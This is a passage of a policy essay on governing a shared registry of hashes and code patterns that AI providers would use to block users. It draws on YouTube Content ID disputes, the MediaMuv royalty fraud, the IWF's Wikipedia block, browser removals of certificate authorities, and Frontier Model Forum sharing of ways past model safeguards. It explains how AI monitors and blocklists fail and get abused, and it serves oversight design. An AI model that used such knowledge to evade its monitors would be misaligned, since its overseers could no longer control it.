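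The main weakness is that the party that made the claim also judges the first complaint about it. YouTube argues that it isn't a court and can't determine who owns a work. That argument is reasonable when a licence is complicated, but the arrangement lets a dishonest claimant simply reject the first complaint.

The formal removal process can also fail. In October 2026, Media Nov Records claimed Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube removed the video, put a strike on Shokin's channel and rejected two appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter at 404 Media, saying that the video had received no views, when it had received 125,000. The strike suggests this was a removal request rather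 than a Content ID claim, but a registry could easily have the same problem if its appeals staff mostly trust the contributor.

The threat of a lawsuit may not deter careless claimants either. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that a copyright owner's sincere belief can support a removal request even if the belief is unreasonable. The digital rights group EFF, which represents the journalists who lost, plans to appeal.

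### Why few disputes don't mean few errors

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total. They won 67.42% of those disputes, about 8.7 million, which is 0.35% of all claims. These figures do not by themselves show that more than 99% of claims are right.

The number of successful disputes depends on how many claims are wrong and how often people contest the wrong ones. If everyone who receives a wrong claim disputes it and wins, 0.35% of claims are wrong. If only one in ten does, 3.5% are wrong, and if only one in a hundred does, 35% are. The dispute rate can't show which of these is closest. Successful disputes are also an imperfect count of wrong claims, because a claimant who misses the deadline loses even if the claim is valid.

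Many uploaders have little reason to dispute a claim. In over 90% of claims, the owner leaves the video up and takes the advertising revenue, so an uploader whose video earns nothing loses no money. Other uploaders are afraid to dispute. Most creators interviewed for *We Learn Through Mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) changed or avoided content in advance, partly because they feared penalties and couldn't use the appeals process. YouTube has reduced the risk for at least one newer kind of claim. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that blocks from AI likeness claims carry no strike.

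Most uploaders also give up once a claimant rejects their dispute. In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. Of all appeals, 54% succeeded. In 2025, uploaders who challenged a rejection won 75% of the time. The people who persisted probably had stronger cases than those who stopped, but it seems unlikely that nearly everyone who stopped was wrong.

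A direct test found many more errors. In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos privately and compared Content ID's response with the copyright status of the works. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The first figure depends on the works the researchers chose, so it isn't the share of all YouTube claims that are wrong. But it is much better evidence of errors than the dispute rate, because it doesn't rely on anyone complaining. An AI registry could run the same test with ordinary code and lawful pictures.

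Some creators instead publish videos challenging copyright claims, which Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024) study in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*. Publicity helps people who have an audience, but a developer whose private coding session is stopped by a monitor usually has none, and may be unable to show the code to anyone.

### MediaMuv

Notice to uploaders didn't stop Webster Batista Fernandez and Jose Teran, who collected about $23 million in royalties on more than 50,000 songs they didn't own. Most of their victims were musicians who never received a claim.

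*Plea Agreement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2022) contains Batista's account of how the two men got access to YouTube's content management system. In early 2017 they set up a company called MediaMuv. On 13 February, Batista emailed YouTube under another person's name, falsely said that MediaMuv owned over 50,000 songs, and asked for access to the system. YouTube agreed. MediaMuv also signed a contract with AdRev, a company that manages music rights for clients. Batista admitted to using both routes, although TorrentFreak's later coverage describes AdRev as the only one.

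Batista and Teran paid more than five people to search YouTube for Latin music on which nobody was collecting royalties, and to download it. The two men then submitted the songs as MediaMuv's own. In July 2017 they sent AdRev and YouTube three forged contracts with companies that supposedly managed the artists.

The fraud lasted about four years, until 30 April 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam*. Radio X's *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make $23 Million From YouTube* (2022) describes a warning YouTube received near the start. In May 2017 a rights manager caught MediaMuv claiming a client's song, found that MediaMuv's phone line was disconnected and its Facebook page was two days old, and on 24 May asked YouTube to investigate. YouTube replied that it would help look into the matter.

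The same manager later found hundreds of false claims. AdRev called them clerical errors and repeatedly promised to fix them and repay the money. Complaints worked in a narrow sense, but correcting each claim separately left MediaMuv free to make more. Rights managers keep 10–25% of what they collect, which gives them a reason not to question a profitable client. Prosecutors did not accuse AdRev or YouTube of wrongdoing. An operator that counted successful complaints by contributor would have had good reason to demand better proof from MediaMuv within its first year.

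Many victims couldn't complain because only approved companies could look up who was collecting money from a song. Samuray's manager said the band lost about $65,000 without knowing that there was any money to collect. A registry should therefore also notify the likely owner of any material that somebody registers. For example, if a newly registered code pattern appears in a well-known open-source project, the operator could write to the project's maintainers before the pattern takes effect.

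A court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023), and Batista later received 46 months. The two must pay artists $3.3 million (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*), about 14% of what they took.

### The IWF and a Wikipedia page

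In December 2008 somebody reported a Wikipedia page to the IWF. The page showed the original cover of *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions, with a naked young girl on it. The IWF's analysts judged the picture potentially illegal and added the page to the list of web addresses that British internet providers blocked.

The block affected many people who had never looked at the page. Providers filtered their customers' Wikipedia traffic by sending it through a few shared machines, which made huge numbers of people appear to Wikipedia to be in the same place. Wikipedia's administrators could no longer bar one vandal without barring everyone else. The Register (2008) reported that they stopped people in most of the UK from editing without a registered account.

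The IWF had told the police and a partner hotline abroad about the picture. But it didn't send takedown notices to hosts outside the UK, it said in a statement quoted in Global Dashboard's *Wikipaedophile latest*, so Wikipedia got no warning. Some internet providers also showed an ordinary error message instead of saying they had blocked the page. Wikipedia's volunteers worked out the cause because so many of them saw the effects at once. A small website that lost its British readers this way might have blamed a technical fault.

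Wikipedia appealed, and the IWF reviewed the decision with the police, who confirmed it. According to ITPro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist* (2008), the board still removed the page from the list on 9 December, citing the picture's age and wide availability. McIntyre (2009) quotes the IWF's annual report, in which the charity accepted that its efforts had "the opposite effect" to the one intended.

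An appeals body for an AI registry should be able to consider whether an entry is worth enforcing, as well as whether it fits the definition, and to choose a milder action. In the IWF case, the appeal settled whether the picture fit the definition, but the block was still doing a lot of harm for little benefit. Out-Law's *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban* called the reversal a mistake because the IWF exists mainly to make such pictures less available. That objection is fair if an appeal should only decide whether a picture fits the definition.

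### Getting the correction to every enforcer

Correcting a false entry is fairly simple on YouTube because one company holds the reference files and acts on the matches. When YouTube removes a bad file, it releases every claim that the file produced. An uploader's successful dispute removes the claim from only one video and doesn't by itself remove the file, so the next uploader may have to dispute a claim from the same file.

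If several AI providers enforce the registry, one could still be blocking people with an old copy hours after the operator withdraws Acme's pattern. If ten providers each have an independent 5% chance of missing a correction, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An affected user can't easily check whether every provider has applied the correction, because they may have an account with only one.

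Deleting a false hash from the registry doesn't restore an account that a provider banned last month or correct a report it sent to NCMEC. Providers should therefore store the entry's record number with every action they take because of it. When the operator withdraws an entry, each provider could then find the people the entry affected, undo what it can, and tell the operator when it has finished. Other registries that copied the entry also need the withdrawal notice, or they may supply the false entry again.

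Internet providers also enforced the IWF's 2008 entry in different ways. The security researcher Richard Clayton, quoted in EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture*, attributed most of the differences in the block's effectiveness to the design of each provider's system. If one AI provider bans an account over an entry and another only asks for a different file, the two users may never realise that the same entry affected them both.

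### Expiry

An expiry date removes an entry even if nobody complains. Website certificates expire, and in April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten their maximum lifetime in stages. The limit for new certificates was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200 days. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

The industry could have relied on revocation, in which the authority cancels a bad certificate early. But some software never checks whether a certificate has been revoked, and asking the authority during each connection takes time and can reveal which sites people visit. An attacker who controls the network can also block the request, and browsers have often accepted the certificate when they received no answer. The expiry date is in the certificate, so software can check it without contacting anyone. Supporters of the change also argued that facts about a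 domain become less reliable with age.

A stolen certificate that nobody revokes could once have worked for up to 13 months, but under the 2029 limit it will work for less than seven weeks. Revocation will still be necessary, because that is plenty of time to steal passwords. The limit also covers only the certificates of individual websites, so it wouldn't have removed eMudhra's weak intermediates.

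Software can renew a website's certificate automatically, but renewing a block entry takes much more work if a person has to review it. Reviewing the IWF's whole list every 47 days would take about 25 million assessments a year, 49 times as many as the IWF made in 2025. Even reviewing it once a year would take more than six times as many. Reviewers would have to look at the same abuse repeatedly, and if they fell behind, entries would expire and monitors would start allowing genuine abuse images.

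Renewal would take much less time for a company with a few hundred code patterns. If Acme has 400 patterns and spends five minutes on each, a yearly review takes about 33 hours. Reviewing them every 47 days would take about 259 hours a year, which might persuade Acme to register fewer patterns. That could be a benefit, although the work would burden a small company more than a large one.

Automatic renewal would avoid most of this work, but it would show only that the contributor still existed and still had its signing key. It would remove the patterns of companies that had closed, but it wouldn't catch a pattern that had been wrong from the start. It also wouldn't stop a fraud like MediaMuv's, since people making millions from false entries would keep renewing them.

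Short lifetimes suit permissions best. A tester's permission to attack a hospital's systems can end with the contract, and a tester who still needs it will ask for more time. A yearly review seems reasonable for code patterns. Hashes that trained assessors have checked could stay in force indefinitely, with regular audits of a sample. Unverified hashes might stop triggering automatic action after a few months, with matches still going to a human reviewer, so that a forgotten entry can't keep blocking people and a genuine one isn't lost.

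### Appeals at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal account bans. Anthropic reports that in the second half of 2025 it banned about 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, so roughly 3% of appeals succeeded.

Appeals to Anthropic succeed far less often than disputes on YouTube, but the two rates are hard to compare. A Content ID dispute succeeds if the claimant doesn't reply, whereas Anthropic reviews its own decisions. Spammers and fraudsters may also appeal on the chance that it works. As with YouTube, the number of reversals leaves out people who were wrongly banned but didn't appeal. The totals also don't separate bans that began with a hash match from other bans, so they can't be used to judge the lists.

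Neither company publicly promises to tell a banned user whether an outside list was involved or who made the entry. A user might therefore appeal over something they typed when the real cause was a picture in a folder they uploaded. To correct this, the company's reviewer has to look at the picture, not just confirm that the hash matched.

### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users give them. A service that removes a user's content or suspends an account because of illegal material or a breach of its terms generally has to give specific reasons. It must state the facts behind the decision, whether it used automated means, and how the user can contest the decision. It must also disclose whether it acted on a notice or on its own investigation, but it has to name the sender of a notice only where strictly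 necessary.

An AI provider that downloads a registry's list and checks uploads against it could describe a match as the result of its own investigation. The user would then receive reasons for the decision without learning that a contributor had added the entry. The registry's own rules would have to require providers to disclose this.

Article 20 applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. They must offer a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, so software alone can't decide them. Small companies are mostly exempt.

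YouTube clearly has both duties, and a service where people publish AI-generated videos probably does too. A private chat is harder to classify. The provider may store an uploaded file, so Article 17 could cover a ban over that file, but it doesn't publish the file, so Article 20 probably doesn't apply. It is also unclear whether refusing to analyse some code counts as restricting the user's content. The developer blocked by Acme's pattern might therefore have no right under either article to receive reasons or to complain.

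Google's EU transparency report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not the Gemini chatbot. This omission is only weak evidence about whether Articles 17 and 20 apply to Gemini, because the report covers services that the Commission had designated as very large, and those articles also apply to many smaller ones.

### Notice to real offenders

There is a good case for telling some users very little. A precise notice helps an offender work out what triggered the monitor, and even a vague one might lead them to delete evidence or warn others before the police act.

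The case for keeping the reasons secret depends on how many of the flagged people are innocent. The audit of NCMEC's list found very few errors, so almost everyone whose file exactly matches it has an illegal picture. Some of them may still be innocent, like the app developer who uploaded an AI training dataset without knowing what was in it. In the invented example of Acme's code pattern, however, secrecy would leave 1,000 honest developers confused each day to keep ten thieves from learning why they were flagged.

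For code, the provider could therefore name the contributor and the record number immediately but keep the matching line hidden. An honest developer would know whom to contact, and a reviewer could compare the code with the pattern. The thief would learn that Acme had noticed the theft, but not which line to delete.

For abuse images, the provider could immediately tell the user that it had restricted the account over suspected illegal material and explain how to appeal, without identifying the file or the list. A reviewer with legal authority to see the image would check both the image and the entry. The provider could disclose which list was involved after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the police asked for longer. If the police thought that even a general notice would endanger a child, they could ask the provider to delay that too, but the delay would end by a set deadline unless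 they asked again. The review should start immediately even if the notice is delayed, because a user who doesn't know about a false match can't request a review.

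## Removing a contributor: how browsers withdraw trust

To stop a fraud like MediaMuv's, an operator must be able to remove the contributor as well as its false entries. Root programs have publicly removed contributors several times.

Browsers rarely remove an authority for mistakes alone. Mozilla (2024) counted 136 open incidents between 1 January and 20 May 2024, and the authorities involved included DigiCert and Sectigo, which browsers still trust. Under the test in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), an authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. This test could justify almost any decision, so past cases are a better guide to what gets an authority removed.

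### WoSign and StartCom, 2016

On 17 August 2016, GitHub told Google that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) describes how Google, Mozilla and outside volunteers then investigated in public and found more cases. Most seriously, WoSign kept issuing website certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function, and backdated them. Authorities had to stop using SHA-1 for these certificates by the start of 2016.

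WoSign had also broken Mozilla's policy by buying StartCom, an Israeli authority, without telling Mozilla. According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), the companies' representatives denied both the backdating and the purchase until the evidence proved them wrong. Mozilla gave this deception as its reason for distrusting the companies.

Mozilla decided to keep accepting the certificates that WoSign and StartCom had already issued but to refuse new ones. In *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, Kathleen Wilson (2016) explained that there were too many existing certificates to list the approved domains one by one. Her draft gave two cutoff dates, 1 and 21 October. Some people saw no reason to give WoSign extra time, while others wanted to spare customers who had just bought a certificate. Mozilla chose 21 October. It also stopped accepting audits from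 Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. Google announced its final removal of trust in both companies' certificates the next summer, in *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017).

### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

Symantec was the certificate authority most likely to be too big to remove. Google estimated that Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in January 2015. Its certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks Firefox made, although busy websites inflate that figure.

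On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's mailing list reported suspicious Symantec certificates. Symantec first put the number at 127, but by March the count had grown to at least 30,000. At least four outside organisations could make Symantec's systems issue certificates, and Symantec had not supervised them properly. Google complained that the number rose with each round of questions and that Symantec rarely disclosed a problem until asked.

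Symantec was already under a lighter penalty for its earlier false certificates. Chrome accepted its new certificates only if they were in the public logs, as TuneTheWeb's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* explains. In March 2017 Google proposed three more:

- Chrome would stop showing the verified company name that came with Symantec's extended validation certificates, for at least a year.
- It would accept new Symantec certificates for at most nine months.
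- It would phase out the existing ones over several releases, starting with those that had the longest lifetimes.

Symantec objected strongly, and so did some website owners. One developer couldn't tell from a table of lifetimes and release numbers when a particular site would break. Another complained that Google was hurting thousands of honest sites to punish their supplier. A third suggested starting with a mild warning and making it more severe with each release. Google had considered this, but a browser that shows only a mild warning still sends the user's private data over the doubtful connection.

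Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) described the final plan, which was easier to follow. Starting in April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016. Starting in October 2018, it would reject all other certificates from Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which offered free replacements.

In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that were due to fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. In October the share was still above 1%, according to The Register, and Mozilla postponed its final step by one Firefox release. Google went ahead, but it started with a small share of Chrome users and expanded to everyone over several weeks, as Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes.

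So browsers could remove even an authority as big as Symantec, but its size delayed the removal considerably. Chrome began the last stage 21 months after the first post, and people had to rely on the doubtful certificates in the meantime. The removal also depended on conditions that an AI registry may not have. Any website could get an equivalent certificate from another authority, and DigiCert was willing to take over Symantec's customers. If only one hotline has seen certain abuse images, nobody else can immediately supply those hashes.

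### TrustCor, 2022

The TrustCor case began on 8 November 2022, when Reardon's *concerns about Trustcor* (2022) described links between this small certificate authority and Measurement Systems, a company whose code had spied on users of Android apps. The two companies had registered in Panama a month apart and listed identical officers. Another researcher reported finding Measurement Systems' code in a test version of the app for MsgSafe, TrustCor's encrypted email service. Reardon stated that there was no evidence that TrustCor had issued a bad certificate.

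Mozilla replied about two hours later with a list of questions, a two-week deadline and four possible outcomes, including continued full trust if TrustCor answered satisfactorily and quick removal if it had misused certificates. Between them, Google and Apple added that most of TrustCor's certificates were for eight domains, all belonging to one provider of web addresses, and that its auditor had no other publicly trusted authority as a client. Google said the pattern of certificates didn't show wrongdoing.

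TrustCor answered that it had broken no rules, that the app had never left testing, and that a legal agreement kept investors away from the certificate business. In its first reply, it denied sharing any officers with the other companies. Ten days later, it acknowledged that it and Measurement Systems had shared a group of investors until 2021.

Mozilla found that the two companies had shared officers until at least 2021 and that MsgSafe's servers could read messages the service advertised as end-to-end encrypted. It decided to reject any TrustCor certificate issued after 30 November, 22 days after Reardon's post.

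A company can reasonably object to losing its position because of its associates. But TrustCor had based much of its case for being useful on MsgSafe, so the problems with MsgSafe weakened that case. Removing TrustCor would also disrupt few sites. Mozilla published the facts it relied on and their sources, so TrustCor and everyone else could check its reasoning.

### Entrust, 2024

Entrust's original fault was minor. In March 2024 it learned that about 26,668 of its extended validation certificates lacked a required link to its practice statement. The rules required it to cancel them within five days. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) recounts that Entrust argued the missing link had no effect on security, kept issuing the faulty certificates, and proposed changing the rule. It backed down after heavy criticism, but by 1 May it had cancelled only 55% of the certificates.

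Entrust had a point, since a missing link is a poor reason to take a bank's website offline. But an authority that can't replace certificates quickly after a harmless fault may not manage it after a dangerous one. Entrust had also promised in 2020, after similar incidents, that it would not choose to leave faulty certificates in place.

Mozilla (2024) asked Entrust for a full report, saying that the incidents had been fairly minor at first but that Entrust's response had made them much worse. The report listed a new "change control board" as a completed action, but a reader pointed out that it didn't explain what the board would decide or how anyone could measure its success. Ben Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, concluded that Entrust's new promises were not meaningfully different from the ones it had broken. Google had already announced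 its decision to withdraw trust on 27 June, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments.

Wilkinson (2024) replied for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, accepting that the company had misread the rules and, to give customers flexibility, had allowed them delays that the rules did not permit. Entrust also had a conflict of interest, because its income came from customers who wanted more time and not from the people who relied on the certificates. A contributor to an AI registry could face the same conflict if its clients pay for blocks and the affected users don't.

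### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025

On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives nearly the same reasons it gave for Entrust: compliance failures, unmet commitments and no measurable progress. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), specialists recognized the pattern and were weary of it.

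The announcement doesn't name any incidents. The incident reports are public, but a Netlock customer would have to read them and guess which ones mattered. Mozilla explained its decision much better in the TrustCor case.

### What counted against them

| Authority | Trigger | Main evidence | First alarm to decision | Reach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom | Unauthorised GitHub certificate | False dates, hidden purchase | 68 days (Mozilla) | Too many certificates to list | Cutoff, then full removal |
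| Symantec | Post about suspicious certificates | At least 30,000 badly checked certificates | About 6 months | Over 30% of valid certificates in 2015 | Phased removal, sale to DigiCert |
| TrustCor | Post about company ties | Shared officers, spyware in a test app | About 3 weeks (Mozilla) | Mostly one provider's addresses | Cutoff |
| Entrust | Missing link in certificates | Late cancellation, broken promises | Under 4 months (Google) | No figure given | Cutoff |
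| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Pattern of incidents | Incident reports, unmet commitments | No single first alarm | No figure given | Cutoff |

In most of these cases, the browser makers had stopped believing what the authority told them about itself. That trust matters because browser makers can't constantly watch an authority's machines and must rely on it to report its own mistakes. The seriousness of the original fault doesn't explain the outcomes, since Entrust's missing link was probably less dangerous than some faults that didn't get other authorities removed. A fast reply isn't enough either, since TrustCor answered within hours and was still removed.

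Most of the evidence for this comes from the browser makers, who may emphasise the reasons that are easiest to defend. A better test would compare these authorities with others that promptly admitted equally serious faults.

### Accepting old certificates and refusing new ones

Browser makers used a cutoff date in all five cases. In the simplest version, the browser keeps accepting certificates issued before the date until they expire and refuses any issued later. Websites can then wait until their certificates are due for renewal to switch authorities.

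Browsers can struggle to tell when an authority issued a certificate. Mozilla relied on the date written in the certificate, even for WoSign, which had just been falsifying dates. It threatened to remove WoSign immediately if it falsified them again. SSLMate founder Andrew Ayer, in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (2024), considered this kind of threat nearly meaningless. Firefox did not yet require certificates to be logged, so an authority could backdate a certificate, keep it out of the logs, and probably escape notice. Apple had a safer rule in 2016. It accepted existing WoSign certificates only if they had been logged by 19 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Follows Mozilla And Apple In Blocking New WoSign And StartCom Certificates*.

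Chrome now uses the logs' timestamps. Its cutoff for Entrust was 11 November 2024. If Entrust had signed a certificate on 20 November and backdated it to 1 November, honestly run logs would have stamped it 20 November and Chrome would have refused it. An authority needs a log operator's help to get around this. Chrome's rule for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock uses the earliest timestamp on the certificate, so in principle one dishonest operator would be enough. But the certificate also needs a timestamp from a second operator, and the difference between the two could expose the fraud.

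A cutoff takes effect slowly. Google gave Entrust's customers 137 days' notice, and a certificate issued on the last permitted day could be valid for another 398 days. Chrome could therefore still accept some Entrust certificates nearly 18 months after the decision. This delay will shrink as certificate lifetimes get shorter.

The delay is tolerable when an authority is removed for bad conduct, because most of its old certificates are genuine. Ayer describes the cutoff as a way to retire an authority that is "not immediately dangerous". A cutoff is a poor response to stolen keys, because a thief could make and log false certificates during the notice period and the browser would keep accepting them afterward. Browser makers therefore blocked eMudhra's eight weak keys immediately, and Google used a cutoff only for a root that nobody had shown to be weak.

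Cutoffs also work only in software that supports them. Ayer found that most of the non-browser software that copies Mozilla's list would ignore the date and keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject the old ones too. The problem came up again in *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*, a discussion started by Rowley (2025). Some participants blamed Mozilla's method, and others blamed the projects that copied its list without the conditions. An AI registry could avoid much of this problem by requiring every enforcer to use test entries to show that its monitor handles a cutoff correctly.

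### When nobody is at fault

Browser makers also stop trusting keys for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. On 3 December 2026, Google announced that it intends to make Chrome reject authorities' P-256 keys, a common type vulnerable to future quantum computers, from 15 March 2027. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, explains that website owners need to check every authority key in the chain above their certificate, including intermediate keys. An authority that also has a suitable key of another type can issue them a replacement certificate.

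The rule is in one way harsher on sites than the removal of Entrust was. Website owners get 102 days' notice, and after that Chrome will show a full-page warning for every affected certificate, no matter when the authority issued it. Google hasn't explained why old certificates get no exemption. A plausible reason is that the weakness is in the key itself, so a certificate's age is no reason to trust it.

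A registry will also need general rules like this, for example to retire an old hashing method that produces too many false matches. The operator should announce such a change separately from any penalty, give every contributor the same deadline, and use a test that anyone can apply. Otherwise a careful hotline with old software could seem to have done something wrong.

### A procedure for an AI registry

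The registry's operator should publish the grounds for removing a contributor before a case arises. They could include knowingly making a false entry, hiding a change of ownership, ignoring complaints, and repeatedly breaking promises to improve. The operator probably also needs a general power to remove a contributor after weighing risk against benefit, because no list would have covered TrustCor. When it uses that power, it should publish its evidence and the possible outcomes, and give the contributor a deadline to reply. If the evidence includes abuse images or secret code, the operator can show that material to an auditor and publish a description instead.

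Contributors should file an incident report whenever they find a serious mistake. The report should list the affected entries, explain the cause, and give a date and a measurable result for each promised improvement. The operator should not penalise a contributor just for filing reports, because that would reward those who keep quiet.

The penalties could become stricter in four steps:

| Penalty | When it fits | What happens to entries |
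|---|---|---|
| Notify-only status | Repeated careless errors | A match alerts a reviewer but blocks nothing |
| Narrower scope | Errors in one subject, or against outsiders | Entries work only for certain subjects or accounts |
| Cutoff for new entries | Broken promises or misleading answers | Old entries stay active while the operator reviews them |
| Full removal | Deliberate false entries, or a compromise nobody can date | No entry triggers an automatic action |

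Under notify-only status, alerts should go to the AI provider's reviewers, as in the Husn design, and not to the contributor, who could otherwise keep using them to spy. The operator should also be able to skip steps, so that a contributor caught making false entries on purpose doesn't get three more chances.

A cutoff for new entries works only if the registry's log shows when each entry was added. It also leaves old entries in place, which is mostly not a problem for browsers because certificates expire. A hash or code pattern might stay in force for decades, so somebody has to review the removed contributor's past entries.

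The operator can start with entries from the period of the misconduct and then check a random sample of the rest. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry. Finding none would be reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%, though the sample could easily miss a few planted entries.

The operator also has to replace the protection lost when it removes a contributor. Suppose a removed hotline had contributed 200,000 hashes. If other contributors have already checked 120,000 of them, those can stay active. If the other 80,000 take a minute each to check, four full-time reviewers would need about eight weeks. They could start with the hashes that have matched files recently, and AI providers could send matches on hashes they haven't yet checked to human reviewers.

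A removed contributor can still be useful if somebody else makes the final decision. After browsers stopped trusting its new certificates, Entrust sold certificates that SSL.com and Sectigo issued. Mozilla would have let TrustCor work under another authority only if that authority checked the domains and issued the certificates on its own systems. Similarly, a hotline removed as a contributor could send pictures to another hotline, whose staff would look at each one before signing its hash.

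Permission holders, such as a hospital's security team, need time to get approval from someone else when the contributor that approved them is removed. Many of Symantec's customers ignored even a long warning, so the operator should contact each permission holder directly. It should also have all AI providers use the same cutoff date. Chrome and Firefox chose dates 19 days apart for Entrust, and one participant in Mozilla's discussion worried that a site owner who tested in one browser would wrongly assume the other would behave the same way.

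Finally, a removed contributor should know how to return. Mozilla's draft plan required WoSign to wait until at least June 2017, create new root certificates, pass a full security audit and log every certificate. StartCom could apply sooner if it proved that WoSign controlled neither its staff nor its code. A registry could set similar conditions and start a returning contributor on notify-only status. Matches to its entries would then go to reviewers until the contributor had built a record of accurate entries.

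## Who controls the registry: companies, governments and incumbents

An operator with a good removal procedure may still not use it against a contributor that provides most of its funding. This is one form of capture, which means using control of a registry's rules or contents for one's own ends. A company that helps run the registry could do this, as could a government that forces entries onto it. Capture can also happen gradually, when the organisations in charge keep adding categories to a list that people accepted for a narrower purpose.

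### Browser makers

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla can use their root programs to impose rules that certificate authorities have voted against. In 2019 the CA/Browser Forum voted on limiting new website certificates to about 13 months. Every browser maker that voted supported the proposal, but most authorities opposed it, so it failed. A few months later, Apple announced that from September 2020 its devices would reject new certificates with longer lifetimes, and other browser makers followed. The authorities had to comply, because few websites would buy a certificate that iPhones reject.

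The case for this power is that browser makers have better incentives than authorities. Websites pay the authorities and want cheap certificates and few interruptions, while a browser maker can lose users if false certificates expose their passwords. Browser makers can also act quickly, as Mozilla did when it blocked eMudhra's weak keys in three hours. But hardly anyone chooses a browser for its root program, so the threat of losing users is a fairly weak check on how browser makers treat authorities.

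Some browser makers also have a conflict of interest. Google, Apple and Microsoft run their own certificate authorities, and Mozilla helped found Let's Encrypt. Google announced its authority, Google Trust Services, on 26 January 2017, a week after the first public post about Symantec's suspicious certificates. The evidence gives little support to the suspicion that Google was removing a competitor, since an outsider found the certificates, Mozilla also decided to remove Symantec, and DigiCert took over the business. A better test would be to compare how Chrome treats the same fault at Google's authority and at others, which is possible because authorities publish their incident reports.

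An AI provider that ran a shared registry could have a similar conflict. If it also sold security testing, it would decide which of its competitors could use AI models for the same work.

### What AI companies tell one another

The nearest thing to a shared actor registry among AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the member firms signed it in March 2025 and that six companies have piloted it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

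- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats, including possible attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Companies may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring or profiling attackers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures. Its account describes no automatic bans, and no way for somebody named as a threat to find out or object. That lack of recourse matters much more if recipients ban the person than if they only use the name as a lead.

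Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can produce a cheaper copy. It is often legitimate, but the companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and they accuse Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale.

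The cooperation seems to have been limited. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of competition law, had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". Both accounts can be true if the companies share signs of copying but each decides alone what to do about them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, a list of which would be very close to a registry.

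Distillation is also where capture by AI companies seems most likely. There is a real security reason to prevent copying, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But copying also costs the companies billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to an estimate by US authorities cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The same entry can protect both the public and a company's profits. A start-up that sends a model a million questions to compare it with its own model might look like a copier, and the companies judging it would be its competitors.

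### What competition law would allow

Competition law limits this kind of capture, but it also discourages useful warnings. If several AI companies agree not to serve a particular customer, they may be organising an illegal boycott. Telling one another about an attack is easier to defend, but a company's lawyers may be unable to say quickly how much its researchers can share. US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. As Lawfare points out, the mere perception that regulators might act can deter a cautious company.

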